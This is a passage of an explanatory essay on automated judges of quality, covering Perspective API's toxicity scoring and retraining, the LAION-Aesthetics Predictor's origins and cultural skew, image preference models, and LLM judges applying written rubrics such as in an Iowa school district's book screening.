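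Perspective overrated the toxicity of German, the opposite of its problem with Hindi. In *Toxic Bias* (2023), Nogara, Pierri and colleagues scored German tweets about COVID-19 vaccines, then machine-translated them into English and scored them again. The median score fell from 0.132 to 0.012. On average, a moderator using Perspective would have removed four times as many tweets in German as in translation. Italian tweets scored about the same before and after translation, so it is unlikely that the German scores fell because machine translation softens insults. Ten exact values, to eight decimal places, also made up more than 10% of all scores for tweets from German-speaking countries, which points to a technical fault. Some earlier studies that used Perspective to compare countries had reported that German messages were especially toxic.

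### Retraining without notice

Jigsaw updated its models regularly but didn't let users choose a version, and told them it could not announce every change. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) measured the consequences with RealToxicityPrompts, a set of about 100,000 sentences from the web. Its makers had scored the sentences with Perspective in 2020 and cut each in two. Researchers give the first half, the prompt, to a language model and score its continuation with Perspective.

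Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the RealToxicityPrompts dataset in February 2023. About 10,000 prompts that had counted as toxic no longer did, and 232 changed from non-toxic to toxic. They reported a 49% fall in the number of toxic prompts, although their counts of 21,744 before and 11,676 after give 46%. The dataset's creators had selected its sentences so that a quarter of them, or 25,000, scored 0.75 or more, but only about 5,000 still did after the rescoring.

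The text was identical, so the change in scores came entirely from the model. Much of the change seems to have been an improvement. The largest drops included a sentence about an Indonesian football club with "Semen" in its name, which went from 0.87 to 0.01, and the opening of a definition of arthropods, which went from 0.84 to 0.11. The largest rises were mostly for inventive swearing that the old model had missed. These extreme cases may not be typical, but the old scores would be hard to defend in any of them.

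The improvement to Perspective API made it misleading to compare new toxicity scores with old ones. UDDIA, a method for making language models less toxic, had a published score of 33.2% on a measure that takes the worst of 25 attempts at each prompt. When the same text was rescored, the figure fell to 23.6%. A hypothetical rival method that scored 28% in early 2023 would have looked clearly better than UDDIA's published result, but it would have been worse when both were scored the same way. Studies that copied results from earlier papers could make this mistake, which favored newer methods.

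The same thing happened to HELM, a public benchmark that ranked 37 language models and had been running for about six months. It scored each model when the model was added and didn't rescore it later. Rescoring in April 2023 changed the toxicity figure for 13 models and the rank of 24, since a model's rank also depends on other models' scores. OpenAI's text-curie-001 rose from 35th place to 23rd on the same text. The least toxic models hardly moved, so the changes would have mattered little to anyone who only wanted to know which models were safest.

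### How one tool became the default

Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that use or study Perspective. Of these, 83 tested it alongside other systems, 61 used it to evaluate language models, 50 used it to measure discussion on social media, and 29 used it to filter text for training. The remaining 18 were critiques.

They attribute this popularity first to timing. Perspective arrived in 2017, after several notorious harassment campaigns and in the same year that Germany passed a law requiring platforms to remove clearly illegal content. The service was free, replied within about a tenth of a second and gave a single number that was easy to put in a table. The names of Google and the Times also helped. Existing use then encouraged further use, because a researcher who wanted to compare a new model with the ones in RealToxicityPrompts or HELM needed scores from the same source.

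Familiarity also led people to use Perspective for things it wasn't built to measure, such as political incivility. A study cited by Hartmann and colleagues found that, on tweets by members of the US Congress, no threshold brought Perspective's F1 score above 0.33 against human labels. F1 falls when a program misses abuse or flags harmless text, and a perfect score is 1. The fault lies at least as much with the researchers who chose the tool as with the tool itself.

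Perspective API's role in building language models was more serious because developers and researchers used it at several stages. Developers at Google and DeepMind used it to remove toxic text from their models' training data. Researchers used its scores as labels for training other systems, then used it to grade the results. Hartmann and colleagues argue that errors introduced when the data is filtered become invisible when the results are graded.

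Suppose a scorer wrongly flags 2% of harmless text in standard English and 20% of harmless text in some dialect. Filtering training data with it removes a much larger share of the harmless dialect text, so a model trained on what remains will write less of the dialect. Now suppose the same scorer serves as a benchmark for two models that never write anything offensive. The first uses only standard English, and the scorer flags 2% of its answers. The second writes one answer in ten in the dialect, and the scorer flags 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 20% = 3.8%, so it looks almost twice as toxic. A developer who trusted the benchmark would filter more strictly, and the score would improve because the model would write less of the dialect.

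Tests of Perspective itself could be circular in a similar way. The labels in toxicity benchmarks usually came from the annotation scheme used for Perspective's training data, so a good result showed only that the program had learned that scheme.

It is uncertain how much damage the loop did. Hartmann and colleagues concede that their evidence for it is qualitative and that they have not measured its size. Developers also use other filters and tests, which would dilute the effect. But using the same instrument to filter and to test is enough to create the loop, even without bad luck or bad faith.

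### The case for Perspective

Much of the evidence against Perspective exists because Jigsaw let outsiders study it. Jigsaw released around two million labelled comments, ran public competitions on them, and published an account of Perspective's failure on identity terms. VentureBeat's *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development of AI* describes a release that included the individual judgements of almost 9,000 raters, making it possible to study disagreements that an average conceals. Anyone with access could also submit sentences and see how Perspective scored them. Hartmann and colleagues warn against treating the volume of criticism as evidence that Perspective was worse than closed rivals that nobody can inspect. Rieder and Skop found it far more open than the systems inside social media platforms, although they couldn't establish what was in its main training set and noticed that Jigsaw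 was publishing less over time.

The alternatives to Perspective were not obviously better. In a 2025 evaluation on realistic data, it detected hate speech very poorly but still outperformed the academic models. Human moderators take in context, but they cost far more, and reading abuse all day can do them lasting psychological harm. At its peak, Perspective handled 500 million requests a day. Some of its limits were harder to fix than they look. Jigsaw's researchers found that seeing the previous comment changed how people judged a remark in a significant share of cases, but giving a classifier the same context did not make it more accurate.

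Jigsaw had to retrain Perspective because people keep inventing new slurs and code words, but it can still be criticised for its secrecy about the changes. If it had numbered its versions and kept the old ones available for research, moderators could have used the newest model while researchers used a fixed one. This would have cost money, and Jigsaw was offering the service for free, but Google could have afforded it.

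Websites also had some control over how they applied Perspective's standard. They could move the threshold, choose a score for threats or insults instead of general toxicity, and send Jigsaw corrections when they thought a score was wrong. A browser extension let readers set their own level. But websites couldn't change the definition of toxicity or find out whether anyone had acted on their corrections.

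### Closure and successors

In 2021 Rieder and Skop asked what would happen if Google decided to stop the project. Jigsaw has since announced its end in *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, citing advances in AI, lower demand for a separate tool of this kind and a change in Jigsaw's mission. The announcement offers users no direct help with moving to another service.

Websites can replace Perspective fairly easily. On the support forum of Discourse, which makes software for online communities, operators who asked about the closure were told to use general language models, which can apply a written policy. Researchers lose more, because after December nobody can check an old score or produce a new one to compare with it. Between May and August 2026, Hartmann and colleagues ran 77 datasets through Perspective and published the scores of 5.9 million texts. They have also asked Jigsaw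 to release its models and annotation guidelines.

They set out ten requirements for a successor:

| Technical | Governance |
|---|---|
| Give every version a number that others can cite | Keep it independent of companies and of the systems it grades |
| State what it measures and where that stops applying | Open the model, the training data and the annotation rules |
| Take account of who is speaking, to whom and after what | Define toxicity together with the communities it affects |
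| Make the score show how far people agree | Have outsiders audit it, and publish the findings |
| Test and report on each language separately | Draw funding from several sources |

Most of these requirements would have prevented a particular failure. Numbered versions would have prevented the problem with the HELM ranking, and a score that showed how far raters agreed would have revealed the comments that divided them. But some of the requirements conflict. Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that recording who speaks to whom and publishing details about annotators means holding more personal data about people who may already be targets of abuse. They don't estimate the cost, and they know of no lasting source of funding. The requirements also wouldn't settle what is contested, because affected communities disagree among themselves, and a website that receives a score showing that 60% of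 people object to a comment still has to decide whether to delete it.

They judge that no existing classifier meets both of the first two requirements. The most popular open alternative, Detoxify, runs on the user's own computer, so no company can withdraw it or change it overnight. But its makers trained it on data from Jigsaw's competitions, so a website that switches to it in January will still apply the judgements of Jigsaw's raters.

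## The LAION-Aesthetics Predictor and the quality of images

Developers of image generators have also adopted other people's judgements by reusing a free tool. The LAION-Aesthetics Predictor estimates how much people would like a picture, on a scale from about 1 to 10. Christoph Schuhmann, a German high school teacher who founded the non-profit LAION, made it in 2022 to pick out good-looking images from the web. Developers trained early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion on the images it selected, and researchers still use it to choose training images and to grade generators' output.

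### From a picture to a score

LAION had collected links to 5.86 billion captioned images, more than anyone could look through. The predictor scores each image from its embedding, a list of 768 numbers produced by CLIP, an OpenAI model that learned to match pictures with captions. Pictures with similar content and style get similar lists. *LAION-Aesthetics* (Schuhmann, 2022) describes the predictor as a simple linear model on top of CLIP, so the score is a weighted sum of those numbers. The weights were fitted to human ratings, as in Ellis Page's essay program.

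A single number in a CLIP embedding usually has no meaning that a person could check, unlike each of Page's features. The embedding describes both what a picture shows and how it looks. If raters gave high marks to photographs of mountain lakes, the weights can raise the score of a mountain lake photograph even when it is badly framed.

LAION then applied several thresholds to the 2.37 billion images with English captions:

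| Minimum score | Images kept | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 1.2 billion | 51% |
| 5 | 600 million | 25% |
| 6 | 12 million | 0.5% |
| 6.5 | 625,000 | 0.03% |

The first version of Stable Diffusion used the images that the predictor scored 5 or higher. Raising the threshold to 6.5 removes all but about one in a thousand of these images. Researchers often use the remaining set to refine a working generator, or measure the share of a generator's pictures that score at least 6.5.

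### Contest voters, AI enthusiasts and 18 volunteers

Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, traced the ratings behind the predictor. They pieced the story together from code repositories, a blog post and an unlisted video by Schuhmann that they found through LAION's public chat server. The ratings came from three collections:

| | Photography contests | AI-made images | Logos |
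|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 255,530 | 146,372 | 26,730 |
| Share of training images | 60% | 34% | 6% |
| Average ratings per image | 210 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| Raters | Users of the contest site DPChallenge | 294 AI enthusiasts | 18 LAION volunteers |

The 50 most active enthusiasts gave 87.4% of the ratings for the AI-made images. John David Pressman, who collected the ratings, warned that the raters were probably mostly from the United States and Europe and that their feedback would "lean STEM, fantasy, nerdy, esoteric". Most of these images had a single rating, while the typical contest photo had about 200 votes. Training used each contest photo's average score as one label, so one enthusiast's rating carried about as much weight as 200 contest votes.

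The collections also measured different things. The enthusiasts and volunteers rated each image on its own, but the contest voters judged how good a photo was for a theme, such as skyscapes. Photos entered under themes like fear tended to get lower scores, so an excellent photo of something frightening could have a mediocre score in the training data.

Schuhmann chose the mix of collections by eye, explaining in the video that "from [his] subjective taste" it was best to include each one once. He also relied on his taste to choose the linear model. Some more complex models predicted the human ratings slightly better, but he thought the linear one gave the most appealing results when it ranked LAION's images. This was reasonable, because the ratings covered contest photos, AI images and logos, while the predictor had to sort images from the whole web. But it meant that his taste prevailed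 where it conflicted with the measured error. He was open about this and invited volunteers to improve on his work, but by January 2026 LAION had not released a successor.

### What an average leaves out

Two invented photographs, each with 100 votes, show what happens when a set of votes becomes one label:

| Score | Votes for a calm lake | Votes for a blurred dancer |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 30 |
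| 3 | 0 | 15 |
| 5 | 25 | 0 |
| 6 | 50 | 0 |
| 7 | 25 | 0 |
| 9 | 0 | 55 |
| **Mean** | **6.0** | **6.0** |

The predictor would learn the same score for the photos of the lake and the dancer, even though most voters gave the dancer a 9 and nobody gave the lake more than a 7. If the same 100 people had chosen between the two photos, the dancer would have won by 55 to 45.

A high threshold is especially hard for pictures like the dancer to reach. The lake would reach 6.5 if each voter rated it half a point higher. If the 45 people who disliked the dancer kept their scores, the other 55 would have to give it an average of 9.9 for it to reach 6.5.

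The researchers who published the contest data in 2012 found that the photos that most divided voters tended to be unconventional, for example because the photographer had used a technique in a new way. They kept the full set of votes for every photo, so it would have been possible to train a model that predicted how much people disagree. Schuhmann used only the averages. (For most of the AI images and logos there was no disagreement to record, because only one person had rated them.)

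In *Correct for Whom?*, Goree, Khoo and Crandall tested how well average scores from another photo collection predict what individuals enjoy. They showed pairs of its photos to 165 people in the United States, who could pick one or say they had no preference. The averages correctly predicted between 29% and 58% of each person's choices, and for 12 people they did worse than guessing. Goree and colleagues conclude that average scores represent some people's tastes much better than others', and that demographics such as gender and education don't explain the difference. The test used only 80 choices per person, so chance could account for much of the variation between people. But even for the person whose choices they predicted best, the averages were wrong for roughly two choices in five.

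### Scores for museum art

Taylor and colleagues ran the predictor on 249,351 images of works in the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York. Only 177 scored 6.5 or more. None came from the museum's Islamic, Egyptian or ancient West Asian departments, or from its department for Africa, Oceania and the ancient Americas. The 177 included 72 oil paintings, 60 Japanese woodblock prints, 26 watercolours and 15 photographs. Hokusai and Hiroshige, two Japanese printmakers known for landscapes, made 55 of them.

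They also scored 81,444 works from WikiArt, an online encyclopedia that mostly covers western artists of the nineteenth and twentieth centuries. Of the 214 works by Édouard Cortès, who painted Paris streets, 208 scored 6.5 or above, as did 168 of the 170 by Antoine Blanchard, another painter of cityscapes. One of Picasso's 762 works reached 6.5, and none of the 479 works by Dalí or the 4,968 abstract paintings did.

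Cityscapes did best of all genres, with 12% scoring 6.5 or above against 4% of landscapes, but this may be due to Cortès and Blanchard. If WikiArt files all their works as cityscapes, the two painters account for 70% of the top-scoring cityscapes, and only 4% of other painters' cityscapes reached 6.5. So the predictor may give high scores to something about those two painters' work, such as glowing shop windows on wet pavements, rather than to city views in general.

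Taylor and colleagues compared the captions of images in LAION's data that scored at least 6.5 with the captions of all images that scored at least 4.5. Captions mentioning women were more common among the higher-scoring images than expected by chance, and captions mentioning men or LGBTQ+ people were less common. The word "woman" or "women" appeared in 15,706 captions of the higher-scoring images, "gay" in 102, "lesbian" in 20 and "transgender" in 9.

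This evidence comes from captions, which are an uneven guide to who is in a picture. Terms for Asian and African people did better than terms for Europeans, but Taylor and colleagues suggest that this may be because people rarely mention that somebody is white. A caption can also mention men when the picture shows none, as in an advertisement for men's shoes. A more direct test is to change a face and see whether the score changes. Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, edited 40 attributes of 100 faces, one at a time, and found no clear pattern in the LAION predictor's scores. The five strongest effects were modest, but they included higher scores for earrings and arched eyebrows and lower scores for moustaches, which fits a slight tilt towards women.

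### Culture, flatness and realism

Taylor and colleagues say that the predictor has an "imperial gaze", meaning that it judges art by white western tastes. They allow that a bias towards flat, figurative pictures may be part of the explanation. Their own figures suggest that it is a large part:

| Museum department | Images | Median score | Scored 6.5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Paintings | 2,289 | 5.73 | 35 |
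| Photographs | 6,685 | 5.40 | 15 |
| Drawings and Prints | 60,889 | 5.06 | 13 |
| Asian Art | 30,597 | 4.93 | 60 |
| European Sculpture and Decorative Arts | 37,709 | 4.72 | 1 |
| Africa, the Ancient Americas and Oceania | 6,191 | 4.71 | 0 |
| Egyptian Art | 13,269 | 4.65 | 0 |
| Islamic Art | 13,054 | 4.56 | 0 |
| Greek and Roman Art | 30,011 | 4.29 | 0 |

Greek and Roman art has the lowest median score in the museum, and European sculpture and decorative art has almost exactly the same median as the art of Africa, Oceania and the ancient Americas, so western origin does not explain the differences. These departments consist largely of objects, which are shown in catalogue photographs, often against a plain background. Contest voters would probably give such photographs low scores whatever they showed. The predictor scores the photograph of a vase, not the vase itself, whereas a photograph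 of a painting is nearly the same thing as the painting.

Flatness doesn't fully explain the differences in score either. Drawings and prints are flat, and many in this museum are European, but European paintings reached 6.5 about 70 times as often. The Islamic and Asian departments also hold flat works full of figures and scenery, such as Persian miniatures and Chinese scrolls, yet the only Asian works that reached 6.5 were Japanese. The cause could be a cultural bias or a preference for strong colour and western-style depth, which would itself be partly cultural. The audit's breakdown by department can't separate these explanations, because that would require comparing works in the same medium and on the same subject from different traditions.

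A filter that gives photographs of objects low scores removes more from traditions whose best-known works are carved, cast or woven, whatever the reason for the low scores. The 6.5 threshold is also misleading as a guide to Stable Diffusion, which used 5. The median scores of Picasso, Warhol and Dalí are all above 5, so at least half of their works in the sample would have passed at that threshold. But 15 of the museum's 19 departments, including those for medieval, Egyptian, Islamic, and Greek and Roman art, have medians below 5 and would have lost more than half of their images.

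Taylor and colleagues suggest that the predictor would be better described as a measure of photorealism. This fits the audit's low scores for abstract art but few of its other results. The museum's photographs scored lower than its European paintings, Impressionist works on WikiArt scored about as well as Realist ones, and a Hokusai print scored well despite looking nothing like a photograph. In *HPSv3*, Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025) found that the predictor strongly favours oil painting, and they trained a replacement for that reason. It would be more accurate to say that the predictor favours attractive, colourful pictures of recognisable places and people.

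### Why developers still use it

The predictor is good at filtering out low-quality images, which is most of what developers use it for. Someone who wants to exclude banners and scribbles may not care how it ranks a Picasso. *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025) sorted 39 million images by score and found that the order generally matched human perception, with images that had little colour and too much text at the bottom and professional-looking photographs and paintings at the top.

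Offerman (2023), in *Aesthetics in Visual Training Datasets*, had crowdworkers rate pictures of buildings and found that their ratings only partly matched the predictor's scores and diverged at the extremes. But Offerman also found that Schuhmann's question about how much people liked an image worked as well as alternatives based on psychological research, and that ratings didn't differ by the raters' region. The samples were small, and people may disagree less about buildings than about faces or abstract art.

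Several recent projects use the predictor as a first filter. *Wan* (2025), the technical report on Alibaba's video generator, calls it "widely adopted" and describes using it to discard low-quality images before applying the company's own scoring model. *Growing Visual Generative Capacity for Pre-Trained MLLMs* (2025) kept only the LAION images that scored above 5. In *MONET*, Aubin, Quintana and colleagues (2026) applied the same threshold to the two largest sources of an open dataset of 104 million images, then trained a generator only on that dataset. Anyone who uses the dataset inherits the judgements of the contest voters and enthusiasts, whether or not they know about the predictor.

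The predictor is also used to score finished work. *SemanticDialect* (2026) explains that the "aesthetic quality" measure in VBench, a standard test for video generators, is the LAION predictor's score. *Autoregressive View Model* (2026), from November, still scores every frame this way. A developer who filters training data with the predictor and then reports a VBench score has the same problem as one who used Perspective for both filtering and evaluation, because the test rewards the taste that the filter imposed.

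Nobody outside the companies knows how far the leading commercial generators depend on the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor. Stability AI disclosed that it had trained early versions of Stable Diffusion on LAION's data, but for a 2024 version it mentioned only "filtered publicly available data" and synthetic data. Some developers now use other aesthetic models. *WeLM-Image* (2026) describes one that its makers trained to capture their "internal criteria for visually appealing and trainable images", using comparisons by people or other models. That replaces Schuhmann's taste with a company's, and outsiders can't audit it as Taylor and colleagues audited the predictor.

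### Preference models and their raters

Newer judges of images mostly learn from choices between pictures instead of marks out of ten. These preference models, which are close relatives of the reward models used for text, usually also see the prompt, so they can take account of what the user asked for. The model gives each picture a score $r$, and training adjusts the scores so that their difference predicts which picture people choose:

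$$P(\text{1 preferred to 2}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_1 - r_2)}}$$

With the invented votes above, the model would score the dancer 0.2 higher than the lake, because that difference gives a 55% chance of someone picking the dancer. This is better than a tie, but the model would learn the same difference for two nearly identical lakes if 55% of people happened to pick the first. Its scores therefore can't distinguish strong disagreement from indifference.

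The raters and their instructions vary. PickScore was trained on choices by anonymous users of a web app, who clicked on the image they personally preferred. ImageReward's makers hired a company whose raters mostly had university degrees, according to Caldas Vianna in *Visual Artificial Intelligence's Matter of Taste*, and asked the raters to look for a good match with the text, high fidelity and harmlessness. *Human Preference Score v2* (2023) describes its raters as average people without training in art appreciation. Ten designers in eight countries made the comparisons for *TASTE* (2026), a graphic design dataset.

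Ma and colleagues went furthest in seeking agreement. For HPSv3, 20 professional artists first judged 600 pairs of images. Would-be raters then had to match the artists' judgments on at least 16 of 20 pairs. Between 9 and 19 raters judged each pair in the main dataset, and the model learned only from those pairs where the raters' agreement gave more than 95% confidence. It also learned from choices by users of the image generator Midjourney, who took no test. About 89% of the raters were between 18 and 40, which Ma and colleagues present as an advantage because people that age know current fashions.

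This procedure reduces careless labelling, but it also removes principled disagreement. If raters split 55 to 45 over the dancer and the lake, that pair would almost certainly not be used. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Aesthetic Alignment Narrows Artistic Expression*, object that unconventional tastes would show up in the pairs that HPSv3 discards. They wrote prompts that asked for effects such as poor lighting or clashing colours, and generated one picture that followed each prompt and one that ignored the unusual request. Given the unusual prompt, HPSv3 chose the picture that followed it only 38% of the time, compared with 85% for PickScore and 91% for plain CLIP, which was not trained on human preferences. HPSv3 also gave Munch's *The Scream* a score of 5.23, while polished AI images can score between 10 and 15.

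Guo and colleagues acknowledge that these models find pictures most people like, as their makers said they would. It is a mistake to use such a score to overrule someone who asked for a different kind of picture. PickScore's result also shows that a model can be trained on preferences without ignoring the prompt.

Instructions can change the standard too, as they did for toxic comments. Mannering and colleagues asked 47 people to rank faces and told them that AI had made all the pictures, although half were real photographs. People tended to give higher ranks to the real faces they found more attractive. This effect was weaker, though still present, among those asked to judge "image fidelity/quality" than among those asked for their "aesthetic preference". Of the five preference models the researchers tested, ImageReward, whose instructions contained the least about personal taste, was the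 least affected by attractiveness.

A bias of this kind grows when developers use the scores to steer a generator. Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Bias at the End of the Score*, started with pictures of people of different races and adjusted the pictures to raise their scores, using prompts that didn't mention race. When the scores came from ImageReward or an earlier version of HPSv3, a classifier labelled more than 80% of the pictures of Black people as white after the adjustment. This is plainly an error, unlike a preference for lakes over dancers, because nobody had asked for a different person.

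Another approach is to predict each person's ratings instead of an average. *Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste* (2026) introduces a dataset of 70,000 ratings of 5,000 images that records who gave each rating. A model uses 5 to 15 ratings from a new user to predict that person's other ratings. This could let a generator make a blurred dancer for one user and a calm lake for another. It is less useful for filtering training data, because a developer usually does that once for everybody, before any user has expressed a preference.

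## Language models that judge by a written rubric or policy

The judges of images and comments learned their standards from people's ratings. An LLM judge, a large language model asked to score or compare works, can instead take its standard from a few lines of text. *Who Drifted* (2026), a paper on detecting changes in such judges, uses an ordinary prompt that asks a model to score a chatbot's answer from 0 to 4 on each item of a rubric. A harsher version adds one sentence that reserves 4 for flawless work and requires the lower score in borderline cases. This makes the standard stricter for every later answer, without new labels or retraining.

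But "flawless," like "adequate" in an essay rubric, is open to interpretation, so what counts as a flaw in a particular answer depends on the model.

### Nineteen library books in Iowa

In May 2023 Iowa's governor signed a law that barred school libraries from holding books with "descriptions or visual depictions of a sex act" and required every book to suit the pupils' age. Schools had about three months to comply. Bridgette Exman, an assistant superintendent in the Mason City school district, said it was "simply not feasible" to read every book.

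Popular Science's *School district uses ChatGPT to help remove library books* (2023) describes how a district's administrators compiled a list of commonly challenged books and dropped those that people had challenged for reasons other than sexual content. For each remaining title in the district's libraries, they asked ChatGPT, "Does [book] contain a description or depiction of a sex act?" The 19 books that got a yes, including Toni Morrison's *Beloved* and Margaret Atwood's *The Handmaid's Tale*, went into storage.

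Exman called age-appropriateness "pretty subjective" and the question about sex acts "more objective". The question about sex acts is narrower, but someone still has to decide how explicit a passage must be before it counts as a description. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) gives the Bible as a borderline case.

The wording of the question mattered too. Popular Science asked ChatGPT whether the 19 books contained "explicit or sexual scenes", and it flagged only four. The comparison isn't a fair test of consistency, because a book can mention a sex act without being explicit. But a district that had asked the magazine's question might have kept most of the 19 on its shelves.

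Part of the dispute was factual. Buzz Bissinger, who wrote *Friday Night Lights*, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) that his book "depicts no sexual acts whatsoever", a claim anyone could check by reading it. The district's question gave ChatGPT only a title, so it had to answer from whatever its training data included about the book. Exman, a former English teacher, compared some answers with her own knowledge of the books, and a librarian found nothing surprising on the final list.

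Gur-Arieh and colleagues write that the district screened its entire catalogue, but Pendharkar (2023), in *An Iowa District Used AI to Figure Out Which Books to Ban*, reports a list of about 50 titles. The difference matters because people who had objected to books around the country determined which ones were screened, and a book that nobody had challenged elsewhere stayed on the shelf whatever it contained. For the books on the list, ChatGPT answered a question set by the legislature.

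### Ambiguity collapse

Gur-Arieh and colleagues use the term "ambiguity collapse" for cases where a model applies only one meaning of a word that has several legitimate ones, bypassing the argument people would normally have about the meaning. They distinguish ambiguity from vagueness. "Harmful" is ambiguous because it can refer to physical, emotional or reputational harm. If a policy specifies emotional harm, the word is still vague, because there is no exact point at which distress becomes harm. A longer rubric can remove the ambiguity but will always leave some borderline cases.

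People also collapse ambiguity. The law would have forced Mason City's librarians to answer yes or no even if they had read all 50 books. Gur-Arieh and colleagues give three reasons for treating models differently. Models cost so little to run that one interpretation gets applied to a great many cases, people tend to take a polished answer as final, and there is usually no identifiable author or procedure for contesting it. The last reason seems the strongest in Iowa, because a librarian who had removed *Friday Night Lights* after reading it could have pointed to the offending page.

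One risk they describe is interpretive lock-in, in which an early reading of an open term becomes the default for everyone who builds on it. For example, social scientists might ask a model to label posts as toxic and then publish the dataset. If later researchers treat the labels as ground truth, reconsidering what counts as toxic gets harder with each study that depends on them. Something similar happened with Perspective API's labels. Courts have the same problem with precedent, and some judges deal with it by deciding cases as narrowly as they can. The argument is conceptual and rests on examples rather than measurements. Mason City's decision doesn't fit it well, since the district stored the books while it waited for further guidance.

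There is better evidence that models read open terms differently. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He et al., 2025) tested five judge models on 56 rules from the "constitution" that the AI company Anthropic wrote for its models. On average, the judges read the rules broadly, but this varied with the model and the rule. According to Gur-Arieh and colleagues, the judges disagreed in 85% of scenarios about what benefits humanity.

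That figure may make the judging sound more chaotic than it is. Five independent judges who each gave the more common answer 68% of the time would disagree in 85% of scenarios, if a single dissenter counts as disagreement.

He et al. found that adding guidance on interpretation to the prompt reduced disagreement between models. Gur-Arieh et al. object that this treats a real difference of values as noise, and that agreement might be worse because it would make one interpretation look like the only possible one. Both positions make sense for different purposes. A pupil's mark shouldn't depend on which company's model the school uses, but agreement between models is poor evidence that their interpretation of "benefit" is correct.

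### Moderation policies that a model reads at run time

Some moderation models now work from a policy supplied with each request. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, classifies content under a website's own written policy. Websites can therefore write their own definition of toxicity and quickly revise it, which Perspective API never let them do.

Different models may apply different rules even when given the same written policy. Gur-Arieh and colleagues cite two studies, by Melis and colleagues and by Fasching and colleagues, which found that different models have distinct implicit definitions of hate speech. If a website bans "hate speech" without saying much more, part of its policy therefore depends on which supplier's model it uses.

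Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a pipeline that uses a model's uncertainty. The model judges each post against several paraphrases of the same policy. If the verdicts differ, the post goes back to the policy's writers, because the wording may need clarifying. This method can't catch a term that the model interprets consistently but not as the writers intended.

People who write rubrics also find out what they mean by looking at cases. In 2024 Shreya Shankar and colleagues named this "criteria drift" after observing that people revised their criteria while grading the output of language models. People need criteria before they can grade, but they discover those criteria partly through grading. A policy that nobody has applied yet is therefore a first draft. Revising a prompt takes much less work than relabeling a dataset, although the model must then redo any verdicts it gave under the earlier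 draft.

### JudgeProfile and the weights behind a rubric

A rubric usually lists criteria but not how to weigh them against each other. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) investigates whether LLM judges disagree mainly about this weighting. It divides a judgment into perception, which is how a judge compares two answers on a single quality such as clarity, and prioritization, which is how much weight the judge gives each quality in its overall choice.

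One study collected 50,013 pairs of chatbot answers from 17 public sources. Twenty-one LLM judges each chose the better answer in every pair and separately compared the two answers on 87 attributes. The judges made each attribute comparison twice, with the answers in reverse order the second time, for a total of 182.7 million model calls.

When two judges chose different winners, they still agreed on 85.9% of attribute comparisons, not far below the 91.9% for judges who chose the same winner. For one pair of answers about home workouts, 19 judges split 11 to 8 over which was better. All 19 found the second answer more specific, and all 18 who gave a consistent verdict on insight found the first more insightful.

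The 85.9% is slightly inflated. It leaves out two judges whose verdicts depended heavily on the order of the answers, and including them lowers it to 83.6%. It also counts only comparisons in which each judge gave the same verdict both times, which excludes many close calls. Judges guessing between the two options would agree half the time.

Cao and colleagues then estimated each judge's priorities with a formula much like Ellis Page's, except that it predicts a choice instead of a grade:

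$$P(\text{A wins}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b + w_1d_1 + \dots + w_{87}d_{87})}}$$

Each $d$ shows which answer has more of an attribute, each $w$ is that attribute's weight, and $b$ is a constant. Suppose Answer A is more insightful ($d = 1$), Answer B is more specific ($d = -1$), and nothing else differs. A judge with weights of 0.8 for insight and 0.5 for specificity chooses A 57% of the time. A judge with weights of 0.4 and 0.9 chooses A 38% of the time, although the $d$ values are the same for both judges.

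The estimated weights were stable for each judge but differed between judges, with an average correlation of 0.61. Google's Gemma-4-31B put more weight on following instructions than on correctness, while Gemma-3-27B put more weight on empathy than on correctness. Gallie's bowling teams disagreed in the same way. To the extent that the comparison holds, much of the standard depends on how the criteria are weighted, and an institution that writes a list of criteria leaves the weighting to the model.

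Cao and colleagues also tried setting the weights directly. They kept each judge's attribute comparisons and fitted new weights to part of the reference labels from each source. On the remaining pairs, average agreement with the labels rose from 66.48% to 71.97%, and all 21 judges improved. The average gain fell to 4 percentage points when one source, in which the answers differed clearly in style, was excluded. In a comparison using the same six criteria, reweighting beat a written rubric for three of four judges and practically tied for the fourth.

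An institution can therefore control the trade-offs better with numbers than with words. But the numbers here came from labels, many of which record the preferences of earlier raters or AI systems. Even after reweighting, more than a quarter of the verdicts differed from the labels.

Different priorities don't explain all the disagreement. Agreement between judges who chose different winners varied a great deal by attribute:

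| Attribute | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Harmfulness | 91.5% |
| Hallucination rate | 89.2% |
| Strategy quality | 68.4% |
| Correctness of the final answer | 66.0% |
| Factual accuracy | 64.2% |

Facts can often settle the last two, so much of the disagreement there must be error. Selection probably lowers these figures. Two judges who care about correctness but disagree about which answer is correct will tend to choose different winners, so cases with different winners will include many such disputes. Oddly, agreement is much higher on hallucinations than on factual accuracy, even though a hallucination is a kind of factual error. Perhaps the judges' answers depend partly on what the attribute is called.

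Cao and colleagues found a similar pattern in people. Seven raters agreed on 57.6% of overall choices and 92.8% of attribute comparisons in 21 disputed cases, but this was a small, hand-picked set.

Asking about each attribute separately may matter. In *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025), four older judges scored five criteria and gave an overall verdict in the same reply. On average, their criterion scores left about 55% of the variation in their verdicts unexplained. Scores for different criteria also rose and fell almost together, so separate marks for style, safety and completeness mostly repeated a single impression.

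### No More Marking's AI judges in England

No More Marking, a company that assesses pupils' writing for schools, uses comparisons instead of marks. A teacher chooses the better of two pieces of writing, and an algorithm turns many such choices into a scale from about 300 to 700. In *What is Comparative Judgement and why does it work?*, the company argues that people compare much more reliably than they assign marks from a rubric. It first asked language models for marks, but they made large and inexplicable errors, so it switched them to comparisons too. The models still work from a written standard, which No More Marking describes only as "relevant criteria".

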